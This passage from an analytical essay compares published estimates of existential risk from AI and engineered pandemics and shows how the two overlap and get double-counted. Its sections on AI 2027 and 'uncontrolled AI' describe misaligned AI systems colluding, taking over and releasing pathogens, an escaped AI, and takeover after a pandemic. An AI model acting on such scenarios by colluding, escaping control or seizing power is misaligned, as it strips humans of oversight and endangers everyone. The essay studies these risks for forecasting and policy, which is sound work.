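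Leaving that aside, 24 of his 46 percentage points, or 52%, come from something other than a takeover. The contest entrants attributed 51% of their estimated existential risk to causes other than loss of control. The two categories aren't identical and both estimates are guesses, so the match doesn't confirm either. Still, about half of a figure for "AI risk" could come from something other than machines turning against people.

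### What people include in p(doom)

Leaders of AI labs and well-known researchers rarely divide their figures this way. Axios collected several of their estimates in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI might kill humanity within a decade.

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10 to 25% |
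| Elon Musk | about 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10 to 20% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

The estimates may not describe the same event. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", which could be much less severe than extinction. Some people also count the loss of human control over society, which could happen without killing anyone. None of the figures in the list has a time frame, so it isn't clear how to compare them with Ord's estimate for the next 100 years or Carlsmith's for the period to 2070.

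A p(doom) estimate can include AI-enabled and AI-initiated biological catastrophes. Axios mentions AI that helps an attacker make a biological weapon, and a rogue AI that develops one and supplies it to people who want to use it. The second case is hard to classify because the AI starts the plan but people carry out the attack.

None of these people gives the share of their p(doom) that involves a pathogen. The totals are so high that this share greatly affects the implied biological risk. If someone accepts Amodei's range and assumes, purely for illustration, that one in five AI catastrophes would involve an engineered pathogen, the biological part would be 2 to 5%, as high as Snyder-Beattie's or Ord's estimate for all engineered pandemics. At one in 100, it would be 0.1 to 0.25%, still at least ten times the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Someone could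 quote the superforecasters on pandemics and Amodei on AI without noticing that the second figure implies a much higher biological risk than the first.

Such a calculation deserves little weight. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability like this, apparently including himself, is "really just making a wild guess". Multiplying that guess by an invented share only shows how large the biological part of an AI estimate could be, and doesn't produce an estimate of biological risk.

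### AI 2027 and the pathogen as a means

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes a biological catastrophe initiated by AI. In one of its two endings, an American company and a Chinese rival race to build more capable AI, and their systems develop goals that nobody intended. The systems make a deal with each other and come to run a rapidly growing robot economy. In 2030 they kill most of humanity with biological weapons because people are in the way, and drones kill the few survivors. In the other ending, the American side slows down and people remain in control.

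The scenario attaches no probability to the biological attack, but it is specific enough to test what the other estimates include. Carlsmith's estimate covers this ending because a power-seeking AI takes over well before 2070. The contest entrants' 5.7%, Christiano's 11% and almost anyone's p(doom) also include it. Because the weapon is biological, a forecaster asked about extinction from an engineered pathogen could reasonably count the scenario as well.

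By 2030 the AI systems in the story control so much industry that they could probably have killed people in some other way. Better laboratory security or stricter checks on DNA orders might have changed only the method, while preventing the takeover would have saved everyone. On that reasoning, removing AI would eliminate nearly all of the risk in this ending, much more than removing biotechnology would.

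A weaker AI could have fewer options. One example is the escaped system that Snyder-Beattie fears might release a pathogen in desperation. If a pathogen were that system's only realistic way to cause a catastrophe, masks, filtered air and early detection could save civilisation even after developers had lost control of the AI. The risk would then depend on both AI and biotechnology, so removing either might prevent the disaster.

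The drones in *AI 2027* also weaken one of the best arguments against extinction by disease, which is that a pandemic would probably miss some people in bunkers, submarines or remote places. An AI with robots could search for those survivors, which an ordinary pathogen can't do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from a severe pandemic at one in 10,000 might reasonably put it far higher if an AI system caused the pandemic and was still active afterwards. The argument therefore supports a low estimate of the risk from human attackers much better than a low estimate of the risk from this kind of AI, provided that an AI could gain so much power.

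## How one catastrophe can be counted under AI, biology or both

The biological attack in *AI 2027* involves both an AI system that nobody controls and a pathogen, so a forecaster could count it as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. Researchers usually sort estimates by hazard, as Beard and colleagues did with 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. This works for asteroids, which have little to do with the other hazards, but AI and biology are much harder to separate. Anyone who adds published figures for the two can count some catastrophes twice and miss others.

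### Four ways to combine AI and a pandemic

People might use AI to make a biological weapon. AI might also speed up biology in general, so that more laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and both accidents and misuse become more common, even if no attacker asks an AI for help. An AI outside human control might release a pathogen itself. Or a pandemic that humanity could otherwise survive might weaken society enough for an AI to take power.

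An AI's own release of a pathogen is AI-initiated, while the weapons and accidents are AI-enabled. A takeover after a pandemic fits neither label well, because AI may have had nothing to do with the pandemic.

One difficulty in classifying a catastrophe is that it has several stages. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, lists the three he uses: origin (how the disaster starts), scaling (how it spreads across the world) and endgame (how it finishes off the survivors). AI might help an attacker start a pandemic, or it might matter only at the endgame, by taking over a society the pandemic had weakened. In the second case, a forecaster who sorts disasters by how they begin would count the catastrophe as biological, while one who sorts them by how they end would count it under AI.

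The table shows where the four kinds of event would fall in each estimate. "Probably" means the forecaster's definition supports that placement but leaves some doubt, and "left out" means the estimate doesn't cover the event.

| Estimate | People make a weapon with AI | AI speeds up biology | Uncontrolled AI releases a pathogen | Pandemic, then AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | probably biology | probably biology | not stated | not stated |
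| Pamlin and Armstrong | probably biology | probably biology | not stated | not stated |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | left out | left out | left out | left out |
| Ord | biology | biology | AI | probably AI |
| Fodor | probably biology | probably biology | not stated | left out |
| XPT | probably biology | probably biology | not stated | not stated |
| Snyder-Beattie in 2025 | probably biology | probably biology | probably biology | not stated |
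| Metaculus | not stated | probably biology | probably both | not stated |
| 2023 contest essay | AI | probably AI | AI | probably AI |
| Carlsmith | left out | left out | AI | probably AI |
| Christiano | probably AI | not stated | AI | AI |
| Most p(doom) figures | not stated | not stated | probably AI | probably AI |

80,000 Hours relies mainly on the XPT, so its range has the same gaps. The epidemic forecasts aren't in the table because they don't cover existential catastrophes.

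In his 2024 talk, Ord discusses chatbots that help terrorists, and AI that speeds up biology, under pandemics rather than AI. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum post that reproduces the AI section of his book, describes how an AI might seize power, for example by having people under its control use weapons of mass destruction against everyone else. Ord would therefore count a pathogen as an AI risk when an AI is in charge and as a pandemic risk when people are. He may not have had this rule in mind when he chose the numbers for his book, about five years before the talk.

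CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI and national security from a Washington think tank, attributes some of the difficulty of discussing severe AI hazards to "categorical confusion." The table shows much of this confusion. Forecasters differ on whether they count the events in the two left columns under biology or AI, and Carlsmith leaves out both kinds of event.

### What Ord means by "unaligned AI"

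Whether Ord's one in ten for "unaligned AI" can be added to his one in 30 for engineered pandemics depends on what the one in ten covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird didn't think Ord's book defined "unaligned AI" precisely. He lists five problems the term might include, and which of them it includes affects whether it would cover a catastrophe caused by a terrorist who made a pathogen with AI's help.

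| Aird's possible meaning | Does it cover the terrorist? |
|---|---|
| The AI isn't trying to follow its operators' instructions or values | No, because this AI obeys the terrorist |
| The AI tries to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake | No, though it could cover an AI's mistake in a laboratory |
| The AI does what its operators want, but not what humanity wants | Yes |
| The AI follows the values people think they have, but not their true values | No |
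| An AI without goals of its own destabilises the world as a side effect | Probably not, though it could cover faster progress in biology |

Aird sees three possibilities. Ord's one-in-ten estimate may cover all five problems. It may cover only some of them because Ord considers the others negligible. Or it may cover only some, while the others are serious risks that he didn't estimate directly.

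If Ord's one-in-ten figure for AI covers all five problems, it includes AI-assisted attacks, and his one-in-30 figure for engineered pandemics may count them again. If Ord considers misuse negligible, it hardly affects the total. Aird doubts that Ord does, because Ord's table includes stellar explosions at one in a billion, and Aird imagines that Ord thinks the other AI problems are riskier than that. If misuse is serious but missing from the AI figure, the total is right only if Ord included it elsewhere.

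Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four problems may contribute a lot, and that none matters more than the other three combined. So if Ord left some of them out, Aird might have reason to worry about AI even more than a one-in-ten risk would warrant.

Ord's book doesn't settle the question. He concentrates on an AI that seizes control, which he considers the most plausible existential risk from AI, and mentions "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" among "other threats". But in his breakdown of the number, the chance that humanity loses control of its future to a more intelligent AI already accounts for the full 10%, which leaves none of it for misuse by people who stay in control. Aird's third possibility therefore seems the most likely.

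Together with the 2024 talk, this suggests that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics don't overlap, so adding them is reasonable. It doesn't show how much help from AI he assumed when he estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, including a 2% chance of one in which the AI uses a pathogen. Suppose there is also a 3.3% chance of a separate biological catastrophe, including a 2% chance of one that people need AI's help to cause, and that at most one of all these catastrophes can happen. The 10% and 3.3% totals match Ord's, but the 2% figures are invented for illustration.

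| Catastrophe | Probability | AI is involved | A pathogen is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI causes it without a pathogen | 8% | 8% | |
| An AI causes it with a pathogen | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| People cause it with a pathogen and AI's help | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| People cause it with a pathogen but no AI | 1.3% | | 1.3% |
| Total | 13.3% | 12% | 5.3% |

AI is involved in 12% and pathogens in 5.3%, but these overlap by 4 points, so the chance of any catastrophe is:

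P(AI or pathogen) = P(AI) + P(pathogen) − P(both)

12% + 5.3% − 4% = 13.3%

Adding 12% and 5.3% gives 17.3%, which is almost a third too high. The same double counting could easily happen with real figures, because a broad p(doom) may include every catastrophe that involves AI, and a broad estimate for engineered pandemics may include every engineered pathogen, whether people or an AI released it.

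The opposite mistake is to leave AI misuse out of both categories. An AI researcher might exclude a terrorist's AI-assisted attack because the AI followed instructions, while a biosecurity researcher might exclude it because it needed AI. Adding their figures gives 10% + 1.3%, or 11.3%, which is 15% too low. Neither Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI nor Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from past attacks includes a future terrorist using an AI that follows instructions, so their sum would omit that risk.

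Applying the same rule to AI and biology avoids both mistakes. Sorting by who is in charge gives 10% for AI and 3.3% for biology. Sorting by weapon gives 8% for AI without a pathogen and 5.3% for biology. Either pair adds up to 13.3%, but the second makes the biological risk look 60% larger even though the underlying risks are the same. Mixing the rules by adding 10% for AI to 5.3% for biology gives 15.3%, which is too high because it includes the AI's own use of pathogens twice.

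### Shares that add up to more than 100%

If removing AI would prevent every catastrophe that involves it, AI's share of the risk in the example is 12 / 13.3, or 90%. On the matching assumption about engineered pathogens, their share is 5.3 / 13.3, or 40%, so the two shares total 130%.

These are but-for shares, or attributable fractions, which measure how much of the risk would disappear without one cause. Catastrophes that need both AI and a pathogen account for 4 percentage points of the risk, and these points count in full towards both shares. Because of this overlap, removing both AI and pathogens would prevent only 13.3 points, less than the sum of the two shares.

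The same thing happens in medicine. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that damages a child's brain only if the child eats normal amounts of a common nutrient. The inherited defect is responsible for 100% of the damage, and so is the diet. Doctors can prevent most of the harm by changing the diet, even though the disorder is genetic. Similarly, a 90% share for AI doesn't mean that biosecurity can affect only the other 10%.

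A cause can also be involved in a catastrophe without being necessary for it. The AI systems in *AI 2027* could probably have killed people without a pathogen. If that were true of all the AI-initiated attacks in the example, removing pathogens would prevent only the 3.3 points that people cause, and pathogens' share would fall from 40% to 25%. Similarly, some people who use AI might have succeeded without it. If half the AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway, AI's share would fall from 90% to 83%. If either of two causes would always be enough by itself, removing just one would prevent nothing, so both shares would be zero.

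To make the shares add up to 100%, we would need a rule for dividing the joint catastrophes. Splitting them equally gives AI 10 points and biology 3.3, which happen to be the original totals. But an equal split is only a convention, and it doesn't measure how much risk a government could remove by acting on one cause.

Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, was asked how likely it is that AI would be "somehow involved" if people caused a biological catastrophe in the next 15 years that killed more than 1% of humanity. He gave no number, but wrote that he "would not be at all surprised" by an AI-enabled catastrophe in that period. He thinks AI will make the "recipe" for a weapon available to more groups, and that skilled teams will use AI to enhance pathogens.

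Even a precise answer to that question wouldn't give the share of catastrophes that would not have happened without AI. An attack would involve AI "somehow" if the attacker had asked a chatbot one unimportant question, even if the attack would have gone ahead anyway. The answer wouldn't give AI's share of existential risk either, because the 1% threshold is far below extinction.

### AI as an amplifier

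*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), RAND's assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, says that AI "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also describes harms that don't depend on those hazards, such as destabilising society and possibly taking power away from people. Its chart of the main risks has separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks, unaligned artificial general intelligence, and intentional pandemics.

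It makes sense to count a pandemic caused with AI's help under biology, because vaccines, masks and early detection work against it as they do against any other pandemic. Listing it as a separate AI risk too would count it twice. But an AI that takes power without using a pathogen is a new hazard rather than a worse version of an older one, so it needs its own entry.

Willis and colleagues give no probabilities for either AI or engineered pandemics, so they don't face the problem of adding them. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little evidence for assessing laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens.

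Willis and colleagues' table of possible remedies shows that the choice of category has practical effects. They mark response and recovery as not applicable for AI, because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain, but for pandemics they recommend developing medical countermeasures faster and communicating better. An official who filed an AI-assisted pandemic only under AI would find no advice on how to respond to it, although most of the advice for other pandemics would apply.

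The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It discusses AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control. In these terms, a terrorist using a chatbot already has the intent and gets capability from AI, whereas an AI releasing a pathogen against its operators' wishes is a failure of control.

In the invented example, AI raises the risk of biological catastrophes caused by people from 1.3% to 3.3%, about two and a half times as high, assuming it prevents none of them. Ord's book points out that AI could also protect humanity from other existential risks. Suppose that AI-designed vaccines and better detection prevent catastrophes that would have added 0.5 points to the risk. Without AI, the risk would then have been 1.8%, so AI adds a net 1.5 points, even though it is involved in catastrophes that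 account for 2 points.

Ord uses a similar idea, the existential risk factor, which is something that may be unlikely to ruin humanity's future directly but makes other catastrophes more likely. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if he knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of his one in six total is 1.7 percentage points, more than he gives nuclear war and climate change combined. Great-power war has no row of its own in his table because its contribution is already counted in the rows for the catastrophes it would make more likely. AI's effect on biology could likewise be part of his one in 30 for engineered pandemics, but Ord doesn't estimate its size.

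A pandemic can be a risk factor too. Ord writes that a global catastrophe may leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks, which describes the case where a pandemic comes first and an AI takes power later. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic, and that the chance of an AI takeover is 10% without one and 20% after one. (All three numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a takeover is:

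0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%

Preventing severe pandemics would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe from 11% to 10%. But a forecaster who sorts catastrophes by how they end would count all 11 percentage points under AI, so the estimate for pandemics would not include this benefit of preventing them.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers who treat artificial general intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly independent problems. It argues that this approach makes it seem sensible to ask which existential risk is biggest. The objection is fair when causes overlap this much. In the example, AI leads biology by 10% to 3.3% under one sorting rule, but by only 8% to 5.3% under the other. The total is the same under both, so overlapping causes are a bigger problem for ranking the risks than for estimating the overall risk.

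### When one catastrophe rules out another

Extinction can happen only once, so one cause rules out any later one, just as a man who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 80. If an AI wipes out humanity in 2040, a pandemic can't do so in 2070.

AI could lower the risk from pandemics without killing anyone. In 2040, for example, it might make defences so good that no later pandemic could threaten civilisation. A forecaster's estimate of pandemic risk over a whole century should therefore depend on what they expect from AI, even if they never think of AI as a biological risk.

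Suppose that the chance of existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic would be one in 30 over the hundred years from 2021 to 2120 if AI never interfered, and that the annual risk is constant. The chance of such a catastrophe by the end of 2040 is:

1 − (29/30)^(20/100) = 0.68%

The estimate for the whole century is 0.68% if AI is certain to end the danger in 2040, for better or worse. If the chance of that is 50%, the estimate is halfway between 0.68% and 3.3%, or about 2%. Ord thinks the danger from pathogens will grow, which would put more of the risk after 2040 and make the reduction in the century estimate larger. Two people could agree about every biological question and still give estimates for the century that differ fivefold, because one expects AI to end the danger by 2040 and the other doesn't.

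A published probability can therefore mean the chance that a pandemic would ruin humanity's future if nothing else did so first, or the chance that a pandemic will do so before anything else does. The difference is small for Ord's numbers. Assuming constant and independent risks, if AI alone has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe and engineered pandemics alone have a 3.3% chance, the chance that a pandemic comes first is 3.2%. But if the risk from AI alone is 90%, that chance falls to 1.3%. Someone who gives a very high probability of catastrophe from AI could therefore give a low figure for pandemics without thinking that pathogens are less dangerous.

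The total also depends on whether the same possible futures are vulnerable to both dangers. The notes on Ord's book describe a check that tries three assumptions: that risks are independent, that they coincide as much as possible and that they coincide as little as possible. For AI and engineered pandemics, his numbers give these totals:

| Relation between the two risks | Chance of at least one |
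|---|---|
| No possible future is vulnerable to both | 13.3% |
| The risks are independent | 13.0% |
| Every future vulnerable to a pandemic is also vulnerable to AI | 10% |

Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. For AI and pathogens, this would put the total between 10% and 13%. A positive correlation seems reasonable for these two, since weak governments and poor international cooperation would make both more dangerous. His numbers don't show how strong the correlation is.

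Reducing one risk achieves less if another catastrophe is likely to happen anyway, because humanity has to avoid them all. On Ord's figures, if the risks are independent, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.97 points, while cutting the risk from pandemics by one point raises it by 0.90 points.

In a discussion of research by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that such effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of his book. The effects are large when one risk is high. If AI had a 90% chance of ending humanity's future, cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point would raise the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by only 0.1 percentage points, because AI would still end humanity's future in nine out of ten cases where a pandemic catastrophe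 was prevented.

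## The figures side by side, and how they have moved since 2020

The first table lists each source's latest probability of existential catastrophe or extinction. Where a source used a period other than a century, the table converts the figure to a risk per century by assuming a constant annual risk. Some figures can't be converted fairly because their period is vague or begins with an event that has no date. The last five rows cover AI catastrophes of every kind, which may include pandemics.

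| Source | Outcome | Period | Method | Per century | Is AI included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | Survey | 2.2% | Unstated |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 100 years | Judgment from earlier assessments | 0.01% | Unstated |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017: laboratory research | Existential catastrophe | 1 year | Calculation | 0.00016 to 0.008% | Excluded |
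| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017: war and terrorism | Existential catastrophe | 1 year | Extrapolation | 0.02% | Excluded |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Personal judgment | 3.3% | People's use of AI, but not an AI's own attacks |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction | 100 years | Chain of five steps | 0.0002% | Unstated |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | Forecasting panel | 0.013% | Unstated |
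| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | Forecasting panel | 1.3% | Unstated |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Threat to human survival | "Our lifetimes" | Personal judgment | Not converted (1 to 3%) | Probably included |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025: mirror bacteria only | Extinction | Unstated | Personal judgment | Not converted (0.25%) | Unstated |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Extinction | 100 years | Other people's estimates | 0.01 to 1% | Unstated |
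| Ord, 2020: unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | Two steps | 10% | AI only |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 | Six steps | Not converted (over 10%) | AI only |
| Contest essay, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | To 2100 | Scenario tree | Not converted (11.7%) | AI only |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly ruined | 10 years after powerful AI | Personal judgment | Not converted (46%) | AI only |
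| p(doom) figures in Axios, 2026 | Varies | None | Personal judgment | Not converted (10 to 99.99%) | AI only |

The figures for engineered pandemics differ more by method than by date. People who work on existential risk give 1% or more when asked for their judgment, while every calculation gives 0.02% or less. The superforecasters used judgment too, but their answer is close to the calculations, so the figures also depend on who is judging.

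The second table lists forecasts of smaller disasters. Its 1.5% is the chance in a single year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The biorisk experts' 1.3% in the first table is a similar number, but it is for extinction, which would kill about 80,000 times as many people.

| Source | Disaster | Period | Forecast | With more AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 dead | 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
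| Parry and colleagues, before the laboratory trial's results | Almost the same | 2028 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the results | Almost the same | 2028 | 0.2% | – |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 1 year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 0.8% | – |
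| XPT biorisk experts, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | To 2100 | 3% | – |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Biotechnology kills at least 10% | To 2100 | 8.1% | – |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Biotechnology kills at least 95% | To 2100 | 0.6% | – |
| Metaculus, 2026 | AI kills at least 95% | To 2100 | 2.6% | – |

### How good the methods are

Beard and colleagues rated the methods behind such figures from Very Low to High. Extrapolation from data got Low for both rigour and handling uncertainty. Personal judgment got Low to Medium for rigour and Very Low for handling uncertainty, partly because people seldom say how unsure they are. Surveys got Medium for rigour.

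Beard and colleagues recommended more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, and suggested it for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, whose method they found opaque. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the panellists see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons and can revise their own.

The XPT, in which people forecast, debated and forecast again, came fairly close to the procedure Beard and colleagues wanted. It was better than one person naming a number, yet the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens still differed by a factor of 100. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters do much worse on events more than a year away, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that runs to 2100.

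### What has moved

Few of these sources can show whether opinion has changed, because that requires the same people or body to have answered the same question twice.

| Who, and about what | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 3.3% (2020) | No new number, no clear direction (2024) |
| Snyder-Beattie: extinction from mirror bacteria | 1 to 2% | 0.25% (2025) |
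| XPT superforecasters: extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.1% (start of tournament) | 0.01% (end) |
| XPT biorisk experts: the same | 0.7% (start) | 1% (end) |
| Parry and colleagues' panel: human-caused epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% (2025) | 0.2% (three months later) |
| Carlsmith: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5% (2021) | Over 10% (2022) |
| Metaculus: AI kills at least 95% of people | 12% (2023) | 2.6% (2026) |

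In his 2024 talk, Ord expected his audience to want new numbers. He said that his old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". But if he chooses among one in 10, one in 30 and one in 100, his private estimate for engineered pandemics could have nearly doubled from one in 30 to about one in 17, or fallen to about one in 55, without changing the figure he publishes.

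Snyder-Beattie lowered his estimate for mirror bacteria because scientists agreed not to create them, which is the clearest case of someone revising an existential estimate because the world had changed. If he used to put that danger alone at 1 to 2%, his total for biology should have fallen by roughly one percentage point, but he gave only the current total, so nobody can check this.

Little can have changed in biology during the few months of the XPT, so the superforecasters' tenfold drop reflects discussion, second thoughts or a change in who answered. There were only seven biorisk experts, so one or two of them could account for the group's rise from 0.7% to 1%.

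80,000 Hours has published several versions of its pandemics profile. In the summary of the March 2020 version, Gregory Lewis described the scale of the problem in words. He called these risks "credible threats" to humanity's long-term future and guessed that a biological disaster would start to threaten civilisation if it killed around 10% of humanity. The organisation's archive page, *Engineered pandemics*, dates another update to January 2025. The 2026 profile gives a range of one in 10,000 to one in 100. This matches the XPT's medians, so it probably replaced a description in words rather than an older range. Later edits to the 2026 text did not change the range.

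### Have forecasts about AI moved more?

Existential figures seem to have stood still, and forecasts of AI's effect on biology have mostly not moved much either. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% depended on AI reaching a certain level of ability, and a similar panel still gave 0.3% after AI had reached it.

Parry and colleagues' panel made the clearest revision, lowering its estimate after the laboratory trial. The same people answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the drop.

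The claim that estimates have been stable since 2020 is closer to the truth for engineered pandemics, but mainly because hardly anyone has asked the question twice. An estimate that nobody has revisited is not evidence that opinion is stable.

Estimates of existential risk from AI have moved in different directions. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled within about a year, while the Metaculus figure fell by a factor of 4.5 in three years. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that decline comes from forecasters expecting AI catastrophes to be less deadly, and most of the rest comes from them attributing a smaller share of all catastrophes to AI. The group of forecasters also changed, so the decline doesn't show that any individual became less worried.

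Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness. Aird's (2020) database of estimates includes a 2017 survey in which the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI was 5%. In a later survey of 2,778 AI authors, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording. The later median was therefore about 10% or lower, which is compatible with anything from no change to a doubling.

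### What agreement near 1 to 3% is worth

The 2008 survey, Ord, the XPT biorisk experts and Snyder-Beattie all give estimates for engineered pandemics in or near the range of 1 to 3%. Their agreement would be impressive if they had reached their estimates separately.

These estimates very likely weren't made independently. The Oxford institute that published the 2008 survey also employed Ord and Snyder-Beattie, and the XPT's organisers recruited some of their experts through groups that study existential risk. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are "unlikely to be very independent", since many of the people who made them had probably seen one another's numbers or talked at length. The nine entries in the biological part of his database come from only five sources, and one of those, Fodor, was replying to another, Ord.

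The figures also come from few people. The 2008 survey had just 13 participants, according to the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review, which Aird cites in a footnote to his forum post *Database of existential risk estimates*. Adding the seven XPT experts, Ord, and Snyder-Beattie brings the total to at most 22.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the connections between them matter. If n estimates are equally reliable, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, together they are worth this many independent estimates:

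n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four uncorrelated estimates count as four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7 (an invented value), they count as 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3, so the other three would add little to the first. Nobody has measured the real correlation, which could be lower, and people who know one another may share good evidence as well as mistakes. I would still count the cluster as one or two opinions, not four.

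Aird particularly worries about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. In the same 2020 post, he bet that most of his readers had seen the 2008 survey's estimates and thought these had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's numbers to take their place, perhaps for another dozen years. So far he seems to have been right. When ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the causes of extinction in 2025, he wrote that "robust likelihoods are not possible" for engineered pathogens, then gave two opinions: Millett and Snyder-Beattie's "extremely low" and Ord's one in 30. He also noted that Ord's total of one in six is similar to the 2008 survey's 19%, though this agreement is weaker support for the figures if one influenced the other.

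Aird tried to reduce anchoring by collecting as many estimates as he could, hoping they would pull readers in different directions. He also put a blank spreadsheet at the top of his post so readers could write down their own numbers before looking at anyone else's.

A database can also spread mistakes. In the May 2020 version, Aird lists Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, which is their figure for natural pandemics and a hundred times lower than the correct 0.01%. He also gives 0.008% as the top of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *annual* range for laboratory pandemics, when it is the top of their range for a century, so that entry is a hundred times too high. Aird does mark both as sources he hadn't properly read. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes his database and Beard and colleagues' original in *Databases of existential risk estimates*,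 and tells researchers not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts" or combine them without checking how they interact.

Better evidence of independence would be fairly easy to collect. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher in Aird's database, said that his 5% for AI was his opinion before he took other people's views into account. If everyone published such an estimate alongside their final one, we could see how much of the agreement came from deference. Asking people again after a couple of years, without showing them their first answers, would also show how stable their judgments are. Beard and colleagues describe a study that did this with experts on sea level. Estimates of existential risk might change a lot. Christiano said of his 2019 AI estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

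### Whether governments should use these numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of extinction from AI at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory or a good track record. Asteroid forecasters can make a reasonable estimate for large impacts from thousands of small ones and some physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a trusted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the published figures "feelings dressed up as numbers".

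Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records don't help, because scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who overestimate very rare events. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The two differ only slightly, and only on the rarest events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

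They also argue that a democratic government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide it. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

The essay applies only partly to engineered pandemics. Past outbreaks and laboratory accidents provide cases for the early stages of a disaster, but there are none for the step from mass death to extinction. The argument about track records applies almost in full, because the superforecasters' 0.01% and the biorisk experts' 1% are in the range where past scores can't be used to tell who is right. Even the epidemic forecasts are hard to test. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, that will favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 1.01, and ten such years would favour it by a factor of only 1.13.

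A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that the uncertainty applies to their own position too. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a judgment about a probability they consider unknowable. The reader added that if policies should be worth having when the risk is negligible, they should also be worth having when it is high. This seems right to me. Governments have to decide how much to spend, and that decision depends on a probability even if nobody names one. Beard and colleagues similarly argue that setting priorities among risks requires numbers. Aird thinks that even poor estimates are probably better than words like "plausible".

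Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to future generations, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

The case for some precautions hardly depends on the probability of existential catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that stockpiling enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers for 20 years would cost around $50 billion. COVID-19 cost the world well over $10 trillion. The stockpile would pay for itself if, on average, it prevented 0.5% of one loss of that size. If the chance of another such pandemic in those 20 years were 20% (an invented figure), the respirators would need to prevent only 2.5% of its damage. Someone who believes Fodor and someone who believes Ord could both support the stockpile, and it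 meets Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

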